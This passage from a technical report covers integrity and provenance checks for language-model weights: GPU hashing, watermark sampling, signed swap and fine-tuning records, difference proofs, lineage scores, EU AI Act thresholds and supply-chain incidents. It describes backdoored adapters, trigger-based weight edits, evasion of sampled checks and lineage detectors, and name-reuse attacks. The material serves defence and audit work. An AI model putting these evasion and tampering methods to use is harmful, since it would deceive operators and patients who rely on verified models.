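An optional plugin can fetch adapters from Hugging Face. If a request names an adapter that the server doesn't have, the plugin looks for it in a list of approved repositories and downloads it. The list limits whose adapters the server will load, but the owner of a listed repository can still change the files.

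vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* includes a warning that run-time loading is a security risk and that only isolated, fully trusted environments should use it in production. The ordinary API key does cover the loading command, unlike the command for updating weights. However, customers use the same key to ask questions, so any of them could load an adapter unless the operator blocks the command separately.

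In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced an attack in which a harmful adapter changed a model's behaviour while the base model stayed the same. It advised operators to turn off run-time loading in production, load only approved adapters at start-up, pin them by SHA-256 digest, sign them, and restrict network access to the server.

Pinning and signing would give each adapter its own record, but a customer would still need to know which adapter was active for a given answer. vLLM lists the loaded adapters with their names, locations and base models, but an adapter disappears from the list when someone unloads it, so the operator also has to log each change. Merging an adapter into the base model is easier to detect, because it produces new weight files that don't match the base model's manifest.

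### Hashing the weights on the GPU

A hash of the weights in GPU memory reflects any earlier changes to them, however they got there. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a tool that computes such a hash as a model loads.

1. The model's tensors arrive in GPU memory, if necessary straight from storage without passing through the main processor.
2. The GPU divides the tensors into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of blocks at the same time.
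3. It combines the hashes into a Merkle root.
4. It compares the result with the publisher's signed record and verifies the signature.

Gan and Ghodsi tested five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The fastest GPU variant was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor, with the highest figure for the hash function SHA3. For SHA-256, which OMS uses by default and which modern processors accelerate in hardware, the best result was about 30 times as fast on the same GPU and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

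The fastest variant also needs little additional GPU memory, 54 MB for the largest model, because it hashes the tensors in place. A simpler variant that first copies all the tensors into one block needed 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. Few operators would accept that on a server whose memory is nearly full.

Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer. An auditor could use these hashes to confirm which layers changed during a fine-tuning run that was supposed to leave most of them alone. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU. The server would have to run the check again after a hot swap to cover the new weights.

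*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel Labs, proposes a similar system for Intel's GPUs and reports that it shortens the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The paper lists hashing on the GPU as available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification have to wait for TDX Connect, an Intel technology that would extend an enclave to include the GPU. Until then, a customer has to trust the host to run the check honestly.

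Hashing on the GPU does not close the check-to-use gap by itself. In Spoczynski and Melara's example code, the loader reads the model file, hashes that copy on the GPU, and then reads the file from disk again to load the model. Their procedure for models that don't fit in GPU memory has a similar weakness, since it discards each piece after hashing it. The check has to cover the copy that the server will use, as Sentry's does.

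A hash of Heron's weights in memory will not match any hash in the manifest, even if the copy is genuine. The server divides the weights among its GPUs, may quantize them, and rearranges them for its routines, so the bytes differ from those in the signed files. According to LMSYS, this conversion gives the same result every time, so an auditor could load the signed files on a matching system, hash the memory, and sign the result as a reference value. The match would have to be very close, because a different type of GPU or version of PyTorch can change the layout.

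SGLang-Omni already has a command that would help detect replaced weights. It computes a SHA-256 hash over each tensor's name, number format, shape and contents, and combines the hashes into one checksum per GPU process. The server can't answer requests until the calculation finishes, so operators of busy services will probably run the command rarely. The checksum is also only as reliable as the server software that reports it.

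### Repeating the check

A single check misses later changes, even if it happens just before the model is used. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps checking while a model runs. It is meant to let device makers stop resellers from replacing the language model on a phone or similar device.

The system doesn't use hashes. Before delivery, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that it produces a secret pattern, a watermark, in response to certain secret inputs. While the model runs, an enclave on the device regularly picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and looks for the watermark. If a layer fails, the device blocks the model. Checking a sample keeps the cost down, but an attacker who changes only some layers may escape for a while. If the model has L layers, the attacker changes t of them, and the enclave examines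 k layers in each of r rounds, the chance of escaping every round is

- P = (C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The enclave checks four of them after every 100 tokens. An attacker who has changed four layers has a 61% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 0.7% chance of escaping it in all ten rounds of a 1,000-token conversation.

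The same formula gives less comforting results for smaller changes.

| Layers changed, out of 36 | Chance of escaping 1 round | 10 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% | Below 0.001% |
| 18 | 5% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

An attacker who needs to change only one layer has almost a one-in-three chance of going undetected for the whole conversation. The formula also assumes that the change stays in place and that a changed layer always fails the check. In one test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four layers of a Llama model, and all four failed. A much smaller edit might leave the watermark intact, whereas a hash would detect a change to a single bit. The system also relies on a hypervisor that watches the memory pages holding the model to catch changes between rounds.

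Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm device with 16 GB of memory. The checks increased the time per token by 8–9% on average. That may be acceptable on a phone, but it would be expensive for a large hosting company. The design would flag a legitimate update as an attack unless the manufacturer had watermarked the new weights too.

Of the checks described here, only repeated ones could detect a change that was not made through software commands. GPUHammer, an attack from 2025, flips bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. The files on disk and their hashes stay the same, and the server records no update. Hashing the weights in memory again would reveal a flipped bit, provided the server had an earlier hash of them for comparison.

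### A signed load followed by a hot swap

Suppose the hospital's hosting company runs version 3 of Heron in an enclave. The enclave uses Modelwrap for the files on disk and hashes the weights once after loading, as in Duddu and He's prototype. The company has left SGLang's update commands switched on because it also trains Heron on customers' feedback.

- At 09:00, the company verifies the files against the publisher's manifest. Every hash matches.
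- At 09:10, the enclave starts and loads the weights. The hospital checks the hardware attestation, which leads to the correct Merkle root.
- At 14:00, the company's trainer sends new weights over a network group. It doesn't set a version label.
- At 14:05, the hospital asks for all the evidence again.

| Record | Result at 14:05 | Does it describe the weights in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest, compared with the files on disk | Every hash matches version 3 | No |
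| Fresh hardware attestation | The same measurements and Merkle root as at 09:10 | No |
| dm-verity | No errors, since nothing has read altered data from the disk | No |
| Signed answers with the start-up hash | The hash of version 3 | No |
| Version label | `default`, as before | No |
| New hash of the weights in memory | A different value from 09:10 | Yes, but it doesn't identify their source |

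All the signatures verify, and nobody has attacked anything. The manifest and the attestation still describe the files and the launch correctly, but they no longer describe the running model. Only the last row shows the change, and the hospital would have that row only if the company had agreed to hash the memory again.

The simplest protection for the hospital is to insist on a server that can't swap weights. SGLang's update commands need an administrator key, and vLLM's need developer mode. If the enclave's measurements cover the server's launch settings, the hospital can confirm that no administrator key is set and that developer mode and run-time adapter loading are off. It should also check for plugins and for vLLM's gRPC interface, which could provide another way to change the weights. A company that doesn't train on its production servers would lose little by agreeing to this.

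### What a record of each swap would need

A service that does need hot swaps could sign a record of each one. Neither SGLang nor vLLM documents such a feature, but most of the parts exist. For the hospital to link the weights in use at 14:05 to something it trusts, a record would need at least the following.

- **The result.** This is a hash of all the weights in memory on every GPU, including adapters, after the final conversion. The record also needs the settings that determine the layout, so that an auditor can reproduce the hash.
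- **The source.** For a published version, this is the root hash of its signed manifest. For weights that come straight from a trainer, it is a signed statement that names the training run and the step. If the update replaced only part of the model, the record should list which tensors.
- **The authorisation.** The record should name the person or system that ordered the swap.
- **The timing.** It should state when the update began and ended, whether it succeeded, and which tokens of unfinished answers came from the old weights.
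- **The position in the sequence.** Each record needs a number and a link to the previous record, so that nobody can remove one unnoticed.

The enclave could link the records in the same way that measured boot extends a register:

- new state = H(old state || H(swap record))

If the enclave signed each answer together with the current state, a customer with the full list of records could recompute the state to find out which weights produced the answer. The enclave itself would have to finish writing the record before answering any request with the new weights. It would also have to block direct writes to GPU memory outside an approved update, because those writes bypass the server's processor.

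The time needed to hash the weights seems manageable. In LMSYS's test, each GPU's share of Kimi K2 was about 32 GB. If large models hash as quickly as the small ones that Gan and Ghodsi tested, a GPU would need roughly one second to hash its share, in addition to the seven seconds the update already takes.

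## Experiments on derived models: what carries over after fine-tuning

A record of each hot swap would show which weights a server holds, but a customer also needs to know how those weights relate to the ones somebody tested. Most derived models differ only slightly from their parent models, but a signature check fails in the same way after a slight adjustment as after a complete replacement, so researchers have developed other ways to connect old weights with new ones.

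### One adapter, kept separate or merged

Suppose a hospital downloads version 3 of Heron, the imaginary medical model, and fine-tunes it on its own discharge letters. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to go with it. The model then computes with

- W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the adapter's rank and α is a fixed scaling number. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. The adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters for this matrix, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

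The product B × A has the same dimensions as W, so merging the adapter into the base model can change all 16.8 million entries of W. The merge changes the hash of the file that holds W, as flipping a single bit would, so the file no longer matches the publisher's manifest.

If the hospital instead keeps the adapter in a separate directory, the publisher's signature still verifies, even though the model now behaves differently. A hash therefore shows whether a file's bytes changed, but not how large or important the change is.

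Signing the adapter as well solves only part of the problem. The value of α is usually in a configuration file, so someone could double the adapter's effect without changing its weights. An adapter trained for version 2 would also fit version 3, because the matrices have the same shape, and both signatures would verify even though nobody had tested the combination. The hospital should sign one statement that covers the base model's root hash, the adapter's weights and the adapter's configuration, and attach its test results to that statement.

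### A signed record for each step

A merged model needs a new manifest, but manifests have no field for the parent model. At CoSAI's second maturity level, publishers are expected to sign the link between a model and its parent. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that signs such links automatically for every step from data preparation to deployment.

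1. A client program hashes everything that enters a training job, including the data, the parent model and the settings, and checks the hashes against a log of known good values.
2. The training code runs in an enclave.
3. The client hashes the result and signs a record with a key generated in the enclave. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input.
4. The client submits the record to a transparency log, an extended version of the one Sigstore uses.

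For Heron's second version, the record would have roughly this form:

- June record = Sign(enclave's key; H(version 2), H(training data), H(March record))

As in Sharif's draft, a customer can trace the records backward. The customer can also require steps in a certain order, such as a safety test before release, and reject a model whose records lack a required step.

The records use C2PA, a format that photo and video publishers developed to document where an image came from and who edited it. Spoczynski and his co-authors tried the system on two fine-tuning jobs, using the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mainly because of the time spent writing the records. They call these tests preliminary. The hardware evidence also covers only the main processor, but nearly all training of large models happens on GPUs.

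Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, include the GPU. Their system runs in an Intel enclave connected to an NVIDIA H100 in its protected mode. After fine-tuning or quantizing a model, the enclave signs a report containing the hashes of

- the old weights, the new weights and the tokenizer,
- the settings and the type of operation, and
- the adapter and the training data, if the operation used them.

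The GPU's own attestation goes into the same report.

The training data caused a difficulty, because large datasets don't fit in protected memory. The enclave has to read examples from the host's disk in random order, and a malicious host could swap them after the enclave had hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each example at the moment the enclave reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results:

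- dataset hash = h(example 1, position 1) × h(example 2, position 2) × … (modulo a large prime)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random sampling doesn't change the hash, but replacing or relocating an example does. Each example takes about 2.4 milliseconds, so the 52,000 examples in the fine-tuning test take roughly two minutes.

The following times are for Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model. For tasks that used data, the data was on disk. The baseline includes the overhead of running in an enclave.

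| Operation | Without the record | With the record | Record's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s | 4.8% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
| Single answer | 15 s | 43 s | 66% |
| Session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% |

Fine-tuning overhead was at most 2.27% for all three models tested. A single answer is slow to produce because the enclave first hashes the whole model, which takes about 27 seconds. A busy service could instead hash the model once at start-up, as Duddu and He's prototype does.

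The test record is the most useful for Heron, because it ties a score to a hash of the weights, a hash of the test questions and the program that computed the score. The inference record has no field for an adapter, so a service that keeps its adapter separate would have to hash it as part of the model.

Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that Atlas is vulnerable to the dataset swap just described because it hashes whole files. They say Atlas shows that files went through the expected steps, while their own system shows that a particular output resulted from a particular operation on given inputs. Neither system shows that the operation was a good idea. If the hospital fine-tuned Heron on poisoned data, every record in the chain would still verify, though an investigator could later use the chain to find all the models derived from that dataset.

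A chain also ends at the first party that doesn't keep records. If a contractor quantized Heron on an ordinary server, the hospital would receive a model with no signed link to anything earlier.

### Proofs about the difference

A signed record of fine-tuning requires trust in the hardware that produced it. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) propose a mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware. The publisher of the base model releases a commitment, a short value that binds the publisher to the weights without revealing them. Whoever fine-tunes the model publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that their difference from the base weights stays within a declared limit. A regulator can check the proof without seeing either model.

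Let Δ = W\* − W₀ be the difference between the new and old versions of a weight matrix. Shang and colleagues define three kinds of limit. The sizes and times below are for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Limit | Condition | Example of a suitable update | Proof size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | √(sum of the squared entries of Δ) ≤ ε | Training that penalizes large changes | 67 KB | 19 s |
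| Rank | rank(Δ) ≤ r | A merged LoRA adapter | 2.2 KB | 29 s |
| Sparsity | At most k entries of Δ are not zero | Tuning a few prompt parameters | 15 KB | 49 s |

The rank proof uses the fact that a matrix of rank r or less is a sum of r terms, each a column multiplied by a row.

1. The hospital commits to the columns and rows that make up its update.
2. Both sides treat each matrix as a polynomial P(x, y), whose coefficients are the matrix entries. The columns become polynomials f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the rows become g₁(y), g₂(y) and so on.
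3. The regulator picks a random point (x, y).
4. The hospital reveals the values at that point, with proofs that they match the commitments.
5. The regulator checks that P_new(x, y) − P_old(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)g_r(y).

If the true rank is higher than r, the two sides are different polynomials, and they agree at a random point with probability at most (4,096 + 4,096 − 2)/q, where q is the number of possible values for each coordinate. With a 256-bit q, this probability is less than 2^−243.

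The other proofs use random sums. To check sparsity, the regulator compares a random weighted sum of all the changes with the same sum over only the declared changes. To check the norm, it adds the changes with random plus and minus signs, because a small Δ rarely produces a large total.

Shang and colleagues tested a complete model by fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with a rank-8 adapter. They divided the model into 73 blocks and applied a rank limit of 8 to the 48 attention matrices, a norm limit of 3.0 to the 24 feedforward blocks and a sparsity limit of 200 to the token embedding. The combined proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the raw difference in weights. It took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. When they tightened the rank limit to 4, the check rejected every attention layer.

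The reported timings are probably too low, because the prototype only simulates one of its main cryptographic components. The norm limit of 3.0 was just above the largest change that occurred, 2.9, so the test shows that the proof runs but not that the limit is sensible.

In 500 simulated attacks of each kind, the prototype caught every update whose rank was too high and every update that changed too many entries. It also caught 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit ε, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. With the stated settings, the regulator accepts any random sum up to about 4.4ε. An update with a norm of 1.5ε would exceed that in only about 0.3% of sums, so 40 sums would catch it about 13% of the time. By the published formula, the check becomes reliable only when an update's norm is nearly three times the limit. The prototype may have used a stricter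 threshold than the paper describes.

Rounding may also be a practical obstacle. The rank check is exact, and if the hospital stores its merged weights with 16 bits each, rounding errors will almost certainly raise the rank of Δ far above 16, so an honest merge could fail the check. Quantization changes nearly every weight in no simple pattern, so only the norm limit could still apply. Shang and colleagues list mixed-precision updates as future work.

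They also prove a lower bound on proof size. Suppose a policy's only rule is that at most a fixed fraction of the n weights, say 10%, may change. Any one-message proof that holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to n. The argument uses a known result about Alice and Bob, who each hold a list of n symbols. Alice may send Bob one message, from which he must decide whether their lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. The length of that message must be proportional to n. If a short difference proof existed, Alice could send it as her message, which would contradict this result.

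The bound allows short proofs that hold only against cheaters with limited computing power, which is the usual standard in cryptography. Groth16, a general-purpose method, produces proofs of 192 bytes. But according to Shang and colleagues, proving the norm limit for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with Groth16 would take about 11 hours, compared with 19 seconds for their method.

### Why a small change in weights can matter

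A limit on Δ is not a limit on behaviour. One example is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a norm limit of 3 and an input vector of length 64.

- If the changes are spread at random over the matrix, they move the output by about 3 × 64 / √4,096 = 3.
- If they all line up with this one input, they move the output by 3 × 64 = 192, and they have no effect on inputs at right angles to it.

The aligned change has rank 1, so it would also pass a rank-8 limit. A backdoor can work similarly, producing a strong response to a chosen trigger and normal behaviour otherwise. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

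Rank and sparsity limits don't restrict the size of a change. A sparsity limit of one weight still allows that weight to become a million times larger. If the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, a norm limit of ε guarantees that the output changes by no more than Lε. For a deep network, L may be so large that this guarantee has little practical value.

A large change in weights can also leave behaviour unchanged. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them, reorder the neighbouring matrix to match, and get a model that gives the same answers. Every shard would have a new hash, and the difference from the original would probably exceed all three limits.

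Shang and colleagues therefore describe behavioural tests as a necessary complement to their proofs. A difference proof can still narrow an auditor's search for a problem, for example by showing that the hospital changed only the attention matrices.

### Kinship inferred from the weights

Many models have no signed history. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5. Model cards can also be false, since anyone can describe a modified copy as trained from scratch. In such cases, the weights may be the only evidence of where a model came from.

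*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models block by block. In common designs, each block adds a correction to its input. One matrix, W_in, expands the signal into a hidden layer, and another, W_out, returns it to its original size.

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices: M = W_out × W_in.
2. Remove the part that lies along the identity matrix: R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the matrix. Independently trained models share this part, so it is no evidence of kinship.
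3. Match each block in one model with the most similar block in the other, using every block once.
4. Average the cosine similarity of the matched blocks. A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none.

Shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect the score, because the rearrangements of W_in and W_out cancel in the product. The examiner scores the reference model against several models known to be unrelated and uses the highest score as the threshold.

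Thakur and Khoury built two test sets with known ancestry. One had 52 pairs of small networks, and the other had 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. The score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both. The language models gave these averages:

| Relation to the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Merged with a rank-8 adapter | 0.998 |
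| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 0.937 |
| Trained from scratch to imitate the original's outputs | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

Comparing the weights directly by cosine similarity did as well as the new score on these pairs. But when Thakur and Khoury disguised the copies by shuffling and rescaling the hidden units of the small networks, direct comparison ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 80% of the time, while their score still made no errors. An existing method that first realigns the units was as accurate as their score but 76 times slower on the language models.

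Llama-2-7B was also compared with ten public models of similar design. Two fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The separation is very clear, but the formal guarantee is weak. If n unrelated models set the threshold, the method guarantees a false-match rate of at most 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven models.

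Several things weaken or defeat the score.

- **Heavy modification.** In the small networks, pruning 85% of the weights lowered the score to 0.58, still above the highest unrelated score of 0.20.
- **Deliberate evasion.** An attacker who altered a small network to hide its origin reached the threshold at a cost of 1.5% in performance. Getting reliably below it cost 12%.
- **A different shape.** Both models need the same number of blocks and the same width.
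- **No access to the weights.** A customer of a hosted service can't use the method and has to test the outputs instead.

The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first.

Cisco's tool, released in April 2026, is meant for routine use. It first compares the two models' configuration files. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five measures from the weights, including the geometry of the token embeddings, the values in the normalization layers and the correlation between corresponding layers. It combines the five measures into a score from 0 to 1. It can also search for a model's likely ancestor among about 150 base models.

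Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs, 55 of them related, and it misclassified four. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which correspond to three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialist field. Performance on other models could be worse because Cisco, according to its README, set the relative importance of the five measures using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one.

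The README also says that if the configuration files match closely enough, the tool reports a confirmed match without comparing any weights. Versions 2 and 3 of Heron have the same configuration, so the tool would correctly confirm that they are related. But it would still confirm a match if an attacker had filled both shards with random numbers.

Even a full comparison of the weights shows only that two models are related, not that they are the same. The faulty version 2, the corrected version 3 and a copy of version 3 with a backdoor would probably all score close to 1 against one another, so a rollback would look like an excellent match. These tools can help the hospital find out whether an unlabelled model descends from Heron, but only a hash can establish that it is the version the publisher released.

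Provenance tools use different definitions of which models are related. Under Cisco's published definitions, the Model Provenance Constitution, a model trained on another model's outputs is a descendant of that model. Thakur and Khoury count the two as unrelated because no weights are inherited. An investigator tracing a stolen model might prefer Cisco's definition, but the weights may contain no evidence that a model was trained on another's outputs.

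Under Cisco's rules, two models count as unrelated when the evidence is unclear. The company reasons that a false match could lead to an unfounded accusation, whereas other reviews can catch a missed one. That seems right for licence disputes. But for a security team looking for every model that inherited a flaw, missing a descendant is the worse error, so a lower threshold for declaring a match would make sense.

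### When tests and documents have to be renewed

Suppose the hospital has a complete record of its fine-tuning and wants to know whether Heron's existing safety results still apply. Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends partly on who made the change.

In its July guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) interprets the AI Act to mean that everything the original provider does after the main training run starts is development of the same model. The provider has to keep the technical documentation up to date throughout. If the model is in the most capable class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, the provider also has to assess the risks continuously.

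Versions 1, 2 and 3 could all legally be the same model, even though their weight files have different hashes. A document that refers only to "Heron" would leave unclear which version it describes, so the publisher should include that version's root hash.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Its documentation then has to cover only the modification and the new training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes an exception for models with systemic risk, where a modifier above the threshold takes on all the additional duties.

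The hospital would be far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. If Heron has 8 billion parameters and the publisher trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the original training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of discharge letters would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or one hundred-thousandth as much. The hospital would have to fine-tune it on more than 3 trillion tokens to become a provider.

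Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says they should then use one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission's earlier draft had a much lower figure, about 3 × 10²¹, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

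The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the threshold never applies to the original provider, so a fine-tuning run that would create a new model if another company did it might not if the original provider did. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the lack of detail about what counts as a significant change, which the Commission will judge case by case. It adds that few current modifications should reach the threshold.

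The Commission set a high compute threshold so that companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork. That is a reasonable way to allocate paperwork, but the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of whether earlier safety results still hold. Removing a model's safety training can take very little compute, and people have published thousands of models advertised as modified this way. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a harmful edit to a few weights may need almost no compute.

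The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. They cover only the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a hospital that uses Heron for patients may have to repeat its tests under other rules, such as those for medical devices, however little compute it used.

The hospital can avoid relying on the legal threshold by attaching each test result to the hash of the exact combination tested and repeating the automated tests whenever that hash changes. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran a 57-subject test on an 8-billion-parameter model and signed the result in less than nine minutes, so repeating such tests is practical even after small changes. Tests that need doctors or security experts cost far more, so the hospital has to judge whether the model's behaviour could have changed enough to justify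 repeating them. Neither the compute used nor the size of the weight difference is a safe guide to that.

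## Case reports: failures in model storage and update systems

A hospital that repeats its tests whenever a model's hash changes can do so only if it notices the change. Many customers request a model by name and trust whatever files the hub, storage service or release system sends back. Attackers and researchers have found several ways to make these systems send the wrong files. Some of the cases in this section involve ordinary software, which attackers have targeted for much longer than models.

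| Case | What changed or could have changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Re-registered Hugging Face names, 2025 | Models behind familiar names | Demonstration |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Code behind existing version tags | Real attack |
| Phi-3-mini, June 2024 | Weights behind an unchanged name | Routine update |
| Diffusers, 2026 | Code in model repositories | Flaw with no known attacks |
| Hugging Face's conversion bot, 2024 | Weights during a change of file format | Demonstration |
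| Vertex AI uploads, 2026 | Model files on their way into Google's cloud | Demonstration |
| Ollama, 2024 | Files on a server that downloads models | Flaw found by researchers |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Internal systems, but no public models according to the company | Real intrusion |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Program code during the build | Real attack |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | New versions of a software package | Real attack |

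None of the four real attacks is known to have altered a published model's weights, so the evidence about weights comes mainly from demonstrations.

### Names that changed hands or target

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. After an owner deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways this can put a stranger's model under a familiar name. Both researchers work for Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

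- **Deletion.** The owner deletes the account and its models. Requests for the old name fail until someone registers it again, so customers at least notice an outage.
- **Transfer.** The owner moves its models to another account, perhaps after a takeover, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers notice nothing. If a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and customers receive the stranger's model.

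Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing hidden code and deployed it. The code, which they later removed, gave them access to the machine that ran the model.

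They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. Some of these references were in default settings or example notebooks, where a company reviewing its own code might not look.

Google's catalogue did have a kind of record, a green check mark showing that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI. But the mark stayed with the model's name after the original files were gone. If Google had stored the model's root hash at verification and compared it at each deployment, the replacement would have failed.

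The customer could also have detected the swap by requiring the publisher's signature. A Sigstore signature is tied to an identity outside Hugging Face, so taking over a name there doesn't let a stranger sign as the old owner.

Since the researchers' report in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocked deployment of those models. A scan that only checks whether an account exists would miss a name that someone re-registered between scans. Saraf and Balassiano say the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

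In March 2025, attackers exploited a similar weakness in ordinary software. They gained write access to changed-files, a component from the tj-actions project that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated builds. Most builds referred to the component by a version tag, a Git alias that anyone with write access can move. The attackers pointed the existing tags at their own commit, which copied passwords and keys from each build into its log. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories.

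GitHub took the component offline the next day, and its maintainers restored the tags and released a clean version. The component's commit history was intact, but there was no signed record of which commit each tag should point to. Builds that referred to an older commit by its hash kept running the old code. GitHub has since introduced immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move.

The attack stole secrets, but the same method could be used to alter weights before they are signed. If a publisher signs models in a GitHub job, any component that runs in the job before the signing step can change the files. If a moved tag had brought malicious code into the release job for Heron, the imaginary medical model, the signature on the altered shards would have carried the correct identity.

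### Pinning to a commit hash

The usual defence against moved names is to pin the download, which means requesting one particular commit instead of a name, tag or branch. Git calculates a commit's hash roughly as

- commit hash = H(hash of the directory, hash of the previous commit, author, date, message)

The directory's hash covers every file in it, including the pointers that hold the hashes of large weight files, so a commit hash also commits to the weights. However, the customer's software must hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the hash in the pointer, or the storage service could return a different file undetected.

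Hugging Face identifies commits with SHA-1, an old hash function that most Git repositories still use. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git has since rejected files that show signs of the known attacks. An outsider still can't create a match for an existing commit, but a signed manifest with SHA-256 hashes protects better against a dishonest publisher.

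| Event | Request by name | Request pinned to the old commit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner uploads new weights | New weights | Old weights |
| A stranger registers the abandoned name and uploads a model | The stranger's model | An error |
| The owner deletes the repository | An error | An error |
| The owner corrects a dangerous fault | Corrected weights | Faulty weights |

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies with sensitive systems scan and verify the model, then copy it to storage they control to avoid the outage described in the third row.

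The last row lists the main drawback of pinning, so pinning works best when the customer also has a reliable way to learn about updates, such as The Update Framework.

Software teams often use automated tools that watch for new versions and propose a new hash. These tools can also bring in an attack. A tool that followed a tj-actions tag during the incident would have replaced a safe hash with the malicious one. The attackers had listed Renovate, one such tool, as the author of their commit.

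A company could wait a week before accepting new versions. That would have been long enough in the tj-actions case, where the attack was discovered within about a day. But the wait would also delay urgent fixes, so it seems sensible to make an exception when the publisher announces a security fix in a signed statement.

A pin also covers only one repository. An adapter's configuration file names its base model, often without specifying a commit. A customer who pins only the adapter could therefore apply it to a base model that has changed, so both need a pin.

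### A routine update that left copies out of date

Publishers also replace weights for ordinary reasons without changing the model's name. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a small language model, in April 2024. In June it trained the model further and uploaded the new weights to the same repository.

The model card for the version with the shorter context window explained the change. The new weights scored 70.9 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, up from 68.8, and 52.3 on a test of producing correctly structured JSON, up from 11.5. The card also included the commit hash of the previous version, so anyone who needed the April weights could still get them.

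Even with such careful documentation, the update affected existing records in several ways.

- If a customer had recorded the hashes of the April shards, a new download by name no longer matched them. The model card explained why, but anyone with write access could have edited the card.
- Customers who had pinned the April commit noticed no change and missed the improvement. For a program that relied on JSON output, it was a large one.
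- Test results from May described the April weights. Anyone comparing them with results from July could have mistaken a difference between two versions for a difference between two test methods.
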